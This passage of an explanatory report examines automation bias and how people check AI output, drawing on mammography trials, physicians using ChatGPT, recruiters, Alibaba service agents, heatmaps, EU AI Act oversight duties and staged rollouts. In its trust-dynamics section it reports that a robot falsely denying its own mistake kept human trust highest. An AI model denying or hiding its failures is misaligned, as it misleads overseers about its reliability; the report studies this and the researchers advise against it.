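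The AI also helped the same readers avoid unnecessary recalls. When it marked something suspicious on a healthy mammogram, they correctly decided against a recall 39% of the time, compared with 21% when they worked alone. In one example, six of the ten readers wrongly marked a healthy mammogram without AI, but only two did so with it. The AI had given the areas it marked low suspicion scores of 10% and 35%.

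Experience offers some protection against wrong advice. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious test mammograms looked, using a standard reporting scale. They saw suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
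|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The comparison does not include ratings made without advice, so these gaps combine the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated. Still, even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

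### How screening can improve while some cancers become harder to find

AI has improved results in real breast cancer screening. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot suspicious areas. The final results, in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues' *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), show that screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* reports that earlier analyses found AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

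AI's effect on interval cancers, those diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one, is less certain. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a 12% difference that could be due to chance, though the trial did show that AI was not substantially worse. Based on the published rates, screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening, and some might never have caused harm.

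MASAI tested the software and radiologists together, so it does not show how radiologists treated the cancers that the AI missed. A 2025 eye-tracking study led by Jessie Gommers gives a clue. Radiologists were more accurate with AI, and they spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast, as AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes. This is efficient if the AI flags most cancers, but any cancer outside the flagged areas gets less attention.

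Suppose an AI flags 90 of 100 cancers, and a radiologist's results change as follows.

| | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Found among the 90 flagged cancers | 70 | 80 |
| Found among the 10 unflagged cancers | 5 | 2 |
| Total missed | 25 | 18 |

With the AI, the radiologist misses fewer cancers overall but more of the unflagged ones. A second radiologist who uses the same AI is also less likely to find these. If two radiologists work without AI and their mistakes are unrelated, an average of 2.5 of the ten unflagged cancers will be missed by both. If both use the AI, the missing flags mislead both of them, and the average rises to 6.4.

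With these numbers, AI makes the radiologist worse overall if it fails to flag more than about 27% of cancers. Alberdi and colleagues deliberately chose a set in which CAD had missed 67% of the cancers, and the AI missed 35% in Taib and colleagues' set. Large losses in those tests are therefore consistent with better results in Sweden.

The Swedish results may not hold everywhere. AJMC (2026), a publication on managed care, notes that the trial covered one country and one round of screening, and that results could differ with less experienced radiologists. That last point matters because wrong suggestions misled inexperienced radiologists most in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. One round of screening also cannot show whether radiologists become less watchful over several years. (A later section covers whether doctors such as endoscopists lose skill after using AI.)

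### Doctors who consult a chatbot

Doctors can be misled by a chatbot's mistakes even after training in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written test cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

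NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* compares physicians who received error-free advice from ChatGPT with physicians who received some wrong advice. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT. The physicians with error-free advice put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other group. On a broader score that also covered their use of evidence and choice of next steps, the groups averaged 84.9% and 73.3%, respectively.

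The second group must have ignored or rejected many of the errors, since half of the advice was wrong but they got about three-quarters of the diagnoses right. The trial had no group without AI, so we cannot tell whether physicians did worse with the flawed advice than they would have alone. We also cannot tell how much the training helped, because everyone received it.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from a capable AI. In another randomised trial on test cases, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to a language model did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning compared with conventional resources. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that the model did well on the cases when it worked alone. Some physicians presumably did not ask for its answer,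 or did not accept it when it was right.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI if they saw its recommendation before making their own judgement. Explanations from a language model had a particularly strong effect when they came first.

### Do recruiters try less when the AI is better?

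The economic argument about checking also applies to office work. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argues that as AI improves, people have less reason to make an effort, just as the bracket inspector's checks become less valuable when the camera makes fewer mistakes. A better AI can even lead to worse decisions. Suppose an AI is right about 80% of job applicants, and a recruiter corrects half of its mistakes without introducing new ones. Together they are right 90% of the time. If a new version is right 88% of the time and the recruiter accepts all its recommendations, accuracy falls to 88%.

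To test the argument, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and judge each applicant's mathematical ability (Collins, 2024, *Human-AI collaboration*). The applicants' data came from an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew their actual scores. Some recruiters, chosen at random, received AI recommendations. Dell'Acqua calls this a field experiment, but it is closer to a trial on test cases because the recruiters were doing a separate job with known answers.

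The online magazine Big Think reports that recruiters with a higher-quality AI did worse than those with a lower-quality one. They spent less time and effort on each résumé, followed the AI blindly and did not improve with practice. Recruiters with the weaker AI stayed more alert and learned to work with it better.

This result alone does not show that a weaker AI is the better purchase. Spending less effort on each résumé also saves money, and the employer would need to know how well the better AI did without a recruiter. If recruiters rarely correct its mistakes, paying them to review every recommendation may be a waste. Real hiring also involves more than mathematical ability, and recruiters who have to answer for the people they choose may take more care.

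### Customer-service agents at Alibaba

In a much larger field experiment, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied 5,940 agents who used text chat to help customers with refunds, exchanges and similar problems on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. All had been in the job for less than a year. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave 2,895 randomly chosen agents an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Agents could send a suggestion with one click, edit it first or ignore it. Two of the paper's six authors work for Alibaba.

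Agents with access to the assistant used it in only 21.5% of their chats, and 17.9% of these agents never used it. When they used a suggestion, they sent it unedited about four times out of five. Sending suggestions unedited became steadily more common during the experiment, while editing them did not. Agents may have learned when they could rely on the assistant, or they may have started to check it less.

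| Outcome | Effect of having the assistant | Estimated effect of using it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of the chat | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Dissatisfied customers | −1.2 percentage points | −5.4 percentage points |
| Customers back with the same problem within three days | No detectable change | No detectable change |

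The first column compares everyone who had the assistant with everyone who did not, and it is reliable because access was assigned at random. The assistant saved about five seconds on an average chat of almost eight minutes. The researchers estimated the second column by, in effect, dividing the first by the increase in use. This works only if having the assistant made no difference to agents who did not use it.

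Agents who had the assistant but never used it provide a check on that assumption. As expected, they did not become faster at identifying problems. But their ratings rose by an estimated 0.039 points, almost as much as the 0.042-point rise for all agents with the assistant. The rise among agents who never used it could be due to chance, but it makes the estimated effect of use on ratings less certain than the effect on speed.

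Agents spent about as long typing as before, but using the assistant made them reply 5.5% faster and send more messages for each one from the customer. Customers wrote shorter messages, sent fewer pictures and more often just agreed. This saved them trouble, but a picture of a damaged product can show an agent that the AI's diagnosis is wrong.

On average, the assistant did not increase repeat contacts, which is some reassurance that faster chats did not leave more problems unsolved. It did not reduce them either, even though 38% of chats were followed by another contact about the same problem. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant gave agents no new solutions or extra authority under company rules.

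The researchers also conclude that agents used suggestions selectively, but agents were only slightly more likely to use suggestions that matched the type of problem they later recorded. The fifth of agents with the lowest customer ratings before the experiment used 40.4% of matching suggestions and 37.0% of mismatched ones. The highest-rated fifth used 19.7% and 15.5%. This suggests that agents were not very good at telling useful suggestions from mistaken ones, though the measure is crude because the researchers counted some harmless general phrases as mismatches.

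### Which agents gained most?

The estimated benefits were greatest for the lowest-rated fifth of agents. Having the assistant raised their ratings by 0.81 points and shortened their chats by 5.7%. For the highest-rated fifth, it lowered ratings by 0.28 points and raised the share of customers who returned within three days by 0.9 percentage points.

Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant caused the decline among the best agents by disrupting their work. Agents typically handled two or three chats at once, and the assistant seems to have led the best agents to spend more time in other chats before returning to a customer. Their replies became slower late in the chat, when the assistant was no longer making suggestions, and more customers came back within ten minutes. Over-reliance does not seem to explain the decline, since the best agents used the assistant less than half as often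 as the lowest-rated fifth.

These differences between agents may be exaggerated. Agents averaged about 37 ratings each before the experiment, so luck alone could easily move an agent's average by 0.3 points. Some agents ranked lowest because of bad luck and would have improved without help, while some of the highest-ranked would have slipped. Comparing agents who had the assistant with agents in the same fifth who lacked it would remove this problem, but the published analysis lists adjustments for each agent and each day and none for how each fifth's ratings changed over time. The estimates are also close to the simple before-and-after changes among agents with the assistant, which were +0.80 for the lowest-rated fifth and −0.16 for the highest.

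An earlier study with a different design, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's *Generative AI at Work* (2025), compared technical support agents who had an AI assistant with those still waiting for it during a staggered rollout. According to Ni and colleagues, agents solved more problems per hour with the assistant, and less skilled and less experienced agents again benefited most. Average customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved changed little.

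This is probably because the assistant spread the best agents' methods, which new staff had yet to learn. If so, a new agent who accepts nearly every suggestion may be making a good choice. The same habit could harm a skilled agent, whose own answer is more often better than the assistant's.

### What agents say about their reliance

Five months after the experiment, Alibaba ran an anonymous survey and received 834 valid responses. About 46% of respondents said they often or always followed the assistant's suggestions, and 67% said they tended to follow them at busy times. But during the experiment, agents had used the assistant slightly less when handling more chats at once. This mismatch is a reason not to treat such answers as records of behaviour, although agents' habits may have changed since the experiment, and being busy can involve more than handling several chats at once.

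Agents' views of their own performance are also uncertain evidence. Among respondents with the highest performance rank, 61% agreed that the assistant improved the quality of their service, but the experiment had found lower ratings among the best agents. About half of the 35 top-ranked agents who left comments were worried about the assistant's accuracy.

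## Does telling workers what a system can and cannot do reduce errors?

The effect on errors depends on what employers tell workers about a machine. The bracket inspector, for example, might get four kinds of information.

| Information | Example for the bracket inspector | How it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | The camera misses one crack in 100 | Deciding how much checking the camera needs |
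| Current state and next action | The lens is dirty, or the robot arm is about to move | Knowing when to stop relying on the machine |
| Confidence in this case | The camera is 62% sure that this bracket is sound | Choosing which brackets to check |
| Reasons for this output | A highlighted patch where the camera detected a crack | Checking the result quickly |

Designers call all of this transparency, but the evidence for each kind is different.

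### Overall reliability and current state

Telling workers a machine's error rate can correct a mistaken belief about how often it fails. An inspector who knows the camera's true error rate can work out whether green-lit brackets are worth checking, without first inspecting thousands of them to learn the rate.

Workers cannot tell from the overall figure which brackets to check. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) partly attributes automation bias in fields such as aviation to operators knowing only how reliable a system is overall, which makes it difficult for them to decide whether to follow its advice in a particular case.

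A reliability figure measured with a clean lens also becomes inaccurate when the lens gets dirty, and a warning about the machine's current state can help. The best evidence for this comes from Legler and Bullinger's robot experiment, in which a status display sharply reduced the number of failures people disregarded.

Wickens and colleagues found that wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than the sudden loss of an aid. If a camera can detect that a photograph is blurred, leaving its lamp off is therefore probably better than showing a green light that may be wrong. This works only for faults the camera can detect, so a camera that cannot measure blur will still show green for a blurred photograph.

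### Confidence in the individual case

McGuirl and Sarter tested whether pilots would do better if an aid showed its current confidence level. Thirty instructor pilots flew a series of simulated approaches with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its confidence level, continually updated. The pilots who saw the updates had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working. Because stalls are a direct measure of performance, this is stronger evidence than a change in trust ratings would be.

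Confidence scores help people choose which outputs to check when they don't have time to check them all. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), an AI judged whether each of 50 beer reviews was positive or negative, and it got eight wrong. Seven of these were among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident. Someone with time to check half the reviews could therefore find seven of the eight errors by checking those 25, compared with about four by checking 25 at random.

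The AI's original confidence scores were a poor guide to its accuracy, so the researchers had to correct them with reviews of the same kind before using the scores. In a factory, a camera trained on clean photographs may still give high confidence scores when the lens is dirty, which would steer the inspector away from the brackets that most need checking. In the trivia matches that Gor and colleagues recorded, confidence scores did little to settle disagreements between people and AI.

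People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence judged 89% of beer reviews correctly, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. Bansal and colleagues did not test people who saw the AI's answers without confidence scores, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from the scores.

A chatbot can express doubt in words instead of a percentage. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with the help of an AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. They seemed to improve because they accepted fewer wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

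People tend to think chatbots are more accurate than they are when the wording of answers doesn't reflect the model's confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's confidence, people became better at judging which answers were right. An employer could ask for an assistant that words its answers this way, but this helps only if the model is less confident when it is wrong.

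### Heatmaps in a Siemens factory

An inspector can use a confidence score to decide which brackets to check, and an explanation might make each check quicker. The best factory evidence comes from a Siemens plant in Zug, Switzerland, where Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested almost everyone on one shift for *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. Each of 48 workers looked at 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a defect such as a missing component, and approved or rejected each board. They had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per image.

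All the workers could compare each board with a picture of a faultless one. They also saw an AI quality score from 0 to 100, and knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes. Half the workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap that coloured the part of the board where the AI detected a possible defect. Both groups saw the same scores, so any difference between the groups came from the heatmap.

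The researchers ran a similar experiment online with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI results accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
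| Wrong AI results overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of faulty items people caught and the share of sound items they passed. Among the factory workers, the median error rate was about five times lower with the heatmap. Both groups worked equally fast, at about five seconds per image.

Most of the improvement with heatmaps came from reducing under-reliance rather than over-reliance. Going by its published accuracy, the AI was wrong about only five of the 200 boards, missing two defects and raising three false alarms. On average, workers accepted about 0.7 of those five wrong results without the heatmap and about 0.2 with it. The number of correct results they overruled fell from about 13 to about 3.

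The missed defects support the same conclusion. Workers without the heatmap missed about five of the 28 defects, while the AI had missed only two, so on average they must have approved at least three faulty boards that the AI had correctly flagged. Without a coloured patch to show them where to look, they probably could not find the defect in a few seconds and decided that the AI had raised a false alarm.

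An error costs the factory the same whichever kind of misplaced trust caused it, so the result is still impressive. But the experiment provides much less evidence about catching the AI's mistakes, because each worker saw only five of them. Defects were also far more common than in normal production, where workers might pay less attention to a heatmap that rarely shows anything. The heatmap also helped people without factory experience, raising their balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points.

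The radiologists' results are less encouraging. With the heatmap, they accepted more of the AI's correct results but also more of its wrong ones. Their ability to tell the two apart, measured by the d′ introduced earlier, hardly changed, from about 0.8 without the heatmap to 0.9 with it. The factory workers' d′ rose from about 2.6 to 4.1. The heatmap seems to have made the radiologists more willing to agree with the AI, which improved their accuracy because the AI was right about 45 of the 50 X-rays.

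The radiologists found the same share of lesions with and without the heatmap, and many more than the AI, which found five of the seven. They improved by raising fewer false alarms, correctly clearing about 77% of healthy X-rays with the heatmap and 68% without it, based on the published rates. This would save patients unnecessary scans, but it does not show that the heatmap helps radiologists find lesions the AI misses.

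### When the highlight is in the wrong place

A heatmap can also direct attention away from a fault. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments simulating a chocolate factory, in which participants decided whether moulds contained faulty bars. Participants always knew whether the AI had classified a mould as faulty, and in half of the experiment they also saw highlights marking the areas behind its decision.

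The AI's highlights made people faster. They reduced errors when they marked the fault, but increased errors when they marked an intact area and the fault was somewhere else. Eye tracking showed that people spent less time searching the rest of the mould, and so looked at the real fault less often. The size of these effects varied a lot between people.

Here the AI could correctly identify a faulty mould but mark the wrong spot. Someone who checks only that spot and finds nothing wrong may conclude that it was a false alarm, so a bad explanation can lead people to reject a correct warning. Alberdi and colleagues found a similar effect in breast screening, where readers with computer marks recalled fewer of the cancers that the software had marked in the wrong place.

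Before buying such a system, a company should therefore ask how often the AI is right and how often its highlights are in the right place. The two rates can differ, and a supplier's accuracy figure may cover only the first.

### Explanations that persuade

Written explanations can make wrong advice more convincing. Bansal and colleagues tested 1,626 people in all, using book reviews and questions from an American law school admission test as well as the beer reviews. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In many earlier studies the AI had been much better than people, so anything that made people agree with it would have improved their results, even if they didn't understand the explanation.

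For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that counted most towards the AI's answer. For the law school questions, it was a short written argument. The researchers based the arguments for correct answers on a textbook and wrote their own for the wrong answers, so a wrong recommendation also came with a plausible reason. Participants received a bonus for correct answers and learned after each answer whether they had been right.

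None of the explanations made people significantly more accurate than they were with the AI's answer and confidence score alone. On the beer reviews, for example, accuracy was 88% with an explanation of the AI's answer and 89% without one. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but they made people less accurate on the beer reviews and law school questions when it was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

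The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, explaining its answer made people about 5% more accurate. Most people could easily see those mistakes themselves, and after noticing a few they may have learned to rely on the AI less. Participants in this task were also the most likely to report ignoring the AI.

Bansal and colleagues tried to make explanations less one-sided. When the AI's confidence was low, their "adaptive" version also showed the evidence for the AI's second choice. In one book review, for example, it highlighted the most positive sentence in one colour and the most negative in another. People agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, as intended. Doubting the AI helps only if people can then find the right answer, and their accuracy did not improve significantly.

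Participants liked the adaptive explanations that people had written. For the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw these explanations found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. The gap was similar in the other two tasks. A company that asked its staff whether explanations helped would hear that they did, even if the explanations had not reduced errors.

### Does the explanation make checking cheaper?

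Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a way to reconcile these results by arguing that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. If reading an explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, people have little reason to read it carefully and may accept the AI's answer. Explanations should reduce over-reliance when they make checking much easier than doing the task alone.

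Researchers tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the highlighted route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced the route could see the mistake.

In the first experiment, the highlighted route made no difference to over-reliance in small mazes, which people could solve easily. It reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, where finding the way out took much more effort than following the highlighted route. The researchers had expected it to help in medium-sized mazes too, but it did not. People may change what they do only when the explanation saves them a lot of effort.

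In other experiments, over-reliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check, for example when people saw a highlighted route instead of a list of directions such as "left, up, right". It also fell when people earned more for a correct answer, which fits Shaw and Nave's results with pay and feedback. In the last experiment, people valued explanations more when the explanations were easier to understand and when the mazes were harder.

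This account fits the Siemens workers well. A heatmap let them start with a single spot instead of having to compare a whole circuit board with the reference picture. The account also fits the law school questions, because judging whether an argument is sound takes much of the reasoning needed to answer the question. For reviews, a few highlighted words do not save anyone from reading the rest if the reviewer's opinion may change halfway through.

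An explanation has to reveal mistakes as well as make checking easier. In the chocolate factory, a highlighted area was easy to check but misleading if the fault was elsewhere. The maze experiments avoided this problem because every wrong route visibly crossed a wall. A heatmap shows radiologists where to look, but it does not help them much in deciding whether a faint shadow is a lesion.

A heatmap would therefore probably help the bracket inspector more with red lights than with green ones. In the earlier example, checking 55 red-lit brackets a shift took almost two hours. If a highlighted patch cut each check to ten seconds, they would take about nine minutes. But when the camera misses a crack, it has no suspicious area to highlight, so the inspector still has to search the whole bracket. Explanations do little to help the inspector find these missed cracks, which are the ones that reach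 customers.

### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed more promise. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better.

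Their analysis found no significant effect of showing explanations or confidence scores. Either could still help in some cases, because the result is an average over very different tasks and designs. For example, a clear picture of a defect may help where a written explanation does not. But the result suggests that adding an explanation to an AI system is unlikely to improve decisions by itself. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* more recently reported similar results. Explanations slightly improved appropriate reliance overall but did not help people override wrong advice.

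In the experiments by Senoner and colleagues, people who saw only the AI's score also did worse than the AI alone. Factory workers reached a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, compared with 95.6% for the AI, and radiologists reached 79.1%, compared with 82.2%. With heatmaps, factory workers did better than the AI by 0.7 percentage points and radiologists by 1.6. Heatmaps therefore improved people's accuracy a lot, but a company might still wonder whether the small gain over the AI alone was worth the inspectors' wages. That depends mostly on which errors the inspectors correct and what those errors would have cost.

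### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for what makers and employers must tell users of some AI systems. Its strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems. These include AI for listed sensitive uses, such as employment and credit assessment (National Law Review), and some AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Makers must also supply clear instructions that cover the system's accuracy. The instructions go to the employer, so workers may never see them unless the employer passes them on.

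Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, makers must provide a high-risk system in a way that lets the people overseeing it understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on the output automatically, which the Act calls automation bias. The article does not require a confidence score for each case, although McGuirl and Sarter's results suggest that one could be more useful than general information about limits.

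Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, employers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Before using a high-risk system at work, they must also tell the affected workers and their representatives that the workers will be subject to it. Other European and national laws on informing and consulting workers still apply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 92*.

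As of December 2026, most of these duties do not yet apply. The EU postponed them in July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, partly because technical standards were late.

| Duty | Date it applies from |
|---|---|
| Employers and makers support their staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025, with a weaker version since 27 July 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses on the Act's list, such as in employment | 2 December 2027 |
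| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Equivalent requirements for AI in machinery, under separate machinery rules | By 2 August 2028 |

The duty already in force concerns "AI literacy". The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives August 2026 as the start of its enforcement. Makers and employers originally had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July, they have only had to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a particular level.

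Many of the systems discussed so far will fall outside the high-risk duties even after 2028. Under the July regulation, AI used only for quality control unrelated to safety is not a safety component, so the bracket camera would probably not count as high-risk unless its failure could endanger people. Systems already in use when the duties begin are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design, although public authorities have a separate 2030 deadline.

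The July regulation moved machinery out of the main part of the Act and obliged the European Commission to add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules. The requirements it must carry over include those on transparency and human oversight, but not the employers' duties in Article 26. Workers who use cobots will therefore have to rely on other laws for the right to be told about the AI in advance, unless that AI is high-risk for some other reason.

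The evidence on explanations and attention gives reason to doubt that awareness of automation bias will prevent many errors. Manzey and colleagues warned participants to check every diagnosis, but some still accepted a wrong one after opening the readings that contradicted it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on makers and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, the employer decides how many applications a recruiter has to review in an hour, even if the maker of the hiring tool describes its limits in the instructions.

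## Does introducing a system in stages keep trust accurate?

Workers learn what a machine can do partly by using it, so a company might introduce one gradually. It could do this in three ways. The bracket factory could install its camera on one line and then add other lines, and so more users, over several months. It could give the camera more autonomy over time, letting it advise the inspector at first and later scrap brackets by itself. Or it could start the camera on scratches, which are easy to detect, before moving on to hairline cracks.

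Adding users slowly limits the damage if the camera performs poorly. Lines that don't have it yet also provide a comparison, as in the staggered rollout to technical support agents that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied. But an inspector who first gets the camera in month six has no more experience of it than the first inspector had in month one. Adding autonomy slowly lets the same inspector see the camera's results before depending on them. Adding harder tasks is riskier for trust, because a camera that detects scratches well may still miss cracks.

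*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) examined how people respond to harder tasks. In an online simulation of a hospital, 16 people chose 60 times between letting a robot deliver medicine alone and steering it themselves. The robot succeeded 75% of the time, whether it had to visit one room or several. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate from these choices when people's trust was high or low. When trust was high, people sent the robot alone on all the one-room deliveries and 91% of those to several rooms. When trust was low, they did so on 51% and 46%.

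People were therefore a little more careful with the harder task, although the robot was equally good at both. The scoring gave them reason to be much more careful with both tasks. A successful delivery by the robot alone earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering the robot earned 30. At a 75% success rate, sending the robot alone earned 12.5 points on average, and it would have had to succeed about 87% of the time to match steering. Some people may have accepted the lower score to avoid the effort of steering.

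### How trust changes with use

Trust tends to grow while a machine works, drop when it fails and recover slowly. In their second life-support experiment, Manzey and colleagues repeatedly asked people to rate their trust in the diagnostic aid on a ten-point scale. One group saw 20 correct diagnoses before the first wrong one. Their trust rose, then fell after the failure to slightly below its starting level. For another group, the aid failed on the first fault. Their trust fell sharply, was still low after five correct diagnoses and took about 20 to recover.

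A careful reasoner would also regain trust slowly after an error. Suppose an inspector thinks a new camera is equally likely to be a good one, which is wrong 1% of the time, or a poor one, which is wrong 10% of the time. After a single error, the camera is ten times as likely to be poor as good. Each correct result then shifts the odds back by a factor of only 1.1 (0.99 divided by 0.90), so it takes about 24 correct results to return the odds to even.

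Trust can recover faster if a robot apologises after a failure. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) had 30 people work with a four-legged robot that fetched building blocks or counted bricks. After a failure, the robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. This restored 44% of the lost trust in the fetching task and 38% in the counting task. Participants' views of the robot's communication recovered more than their views of its competence.

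In the master's thesis *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, Guo (2026) found that trust in a robot returned to its starting level after the robot made a mistake, apologised, explained the mistake and promised to do better. Trust in a human partner fell further after a mistake and did not fully recover.

A quick recovery of trust after a failure can mislead a company running a trial, because an apology does not make the next failure less likely. In the delivery experiment, denying that the robot had made a mistake preserved high trust better than any other message. People with high trust kept it 88% of the time after a denial, compared with 67% after an apology and a promise. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against false denials, but their result shows that a trust survey at the end of a trial may partly measure how persuasive the robot's messages were.

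In the same experiment, people with low trust had about a one-in-five chance of moving to high trust when they let the robot deliver alone and it succeeded. When they steered it themselves, their estimated trust never recovered. Someone who gives up on a machine in the first month may therefore not find out that it has improved.

### Do people check better after the first failure?

A failure during the introduction could be useful if people handle the first failure they meet worse than later ones, which is called the first-failure effect. The life-support experiment described earlier gives some support for this effect, because people who had already seen the aid fail were less likely to follow its wrong diagnosis at the end.

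The early failure also made people check more thoroughly. In the longer sessions, people who had seen one opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for people who had not. This difference lasted the whole two hours even though trust recovered, so a manager who saw only the trust ratings might have wrongly concluded that the early failure no longer had an effect.

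*Misuse of automation*, an earlier conference paper by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey on the same 88 participants, suggested that direct experience of failures may be an effective remedy for complacency. The case for this remedy looks weaker when the results are split by length of use.

| People who followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
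| Aid had never failed before | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Aid had failed once before | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the short sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, an earlier failure made hardly any difference. The numbers are too small to tell whether the protection wore off or the groups differed by chance. If the protection wears off within two hours, one early failure will not keep workers careful for months.

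Other experiments also give mixed results. In Legler and Bullinger's robot study, people without a status display disregarded the second failure in a scenario almost as often as the first. In the three-task experiments, people with the less reliable software had more failures to learn from but monitored it no better. The programmers who supervised a coding agent seemed more careful straight after a visible failure, but no longer seemed so one task later.

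A failure can only teach people something if they notice it and understand that the machine was at fault. That was easy in the life-support task, where the alarm stayed red after a wrong repair. With the cobot, people may have blamed their own hand signals. An inspector who passes a cracked bracket during a trial learns nothing from it unless someone finds the crack and reports back. (A later section covers training that includes deliberate failures.)

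### When a smooth pilot leads to more autonomy

A company might give a machine more autonomy once it has worked for long enough without a failure. Under this seemingly cautious rule, everyone who reaches the next stage has just seen a run with no failures.

Suppose the bracket inspector measures the first 1,000 brackets by hand, and the factory will end the hand measurements if the camera misses no cracks. A camera that misses a crack once in every 2,000 brackets on average has a 61% chance of passing this test. If it passes, its first miss will come after the hand measurements have stopped, when a miss is hardest to notice and the inspector may have concluded from the smooth pilot that checking is unnecessary.

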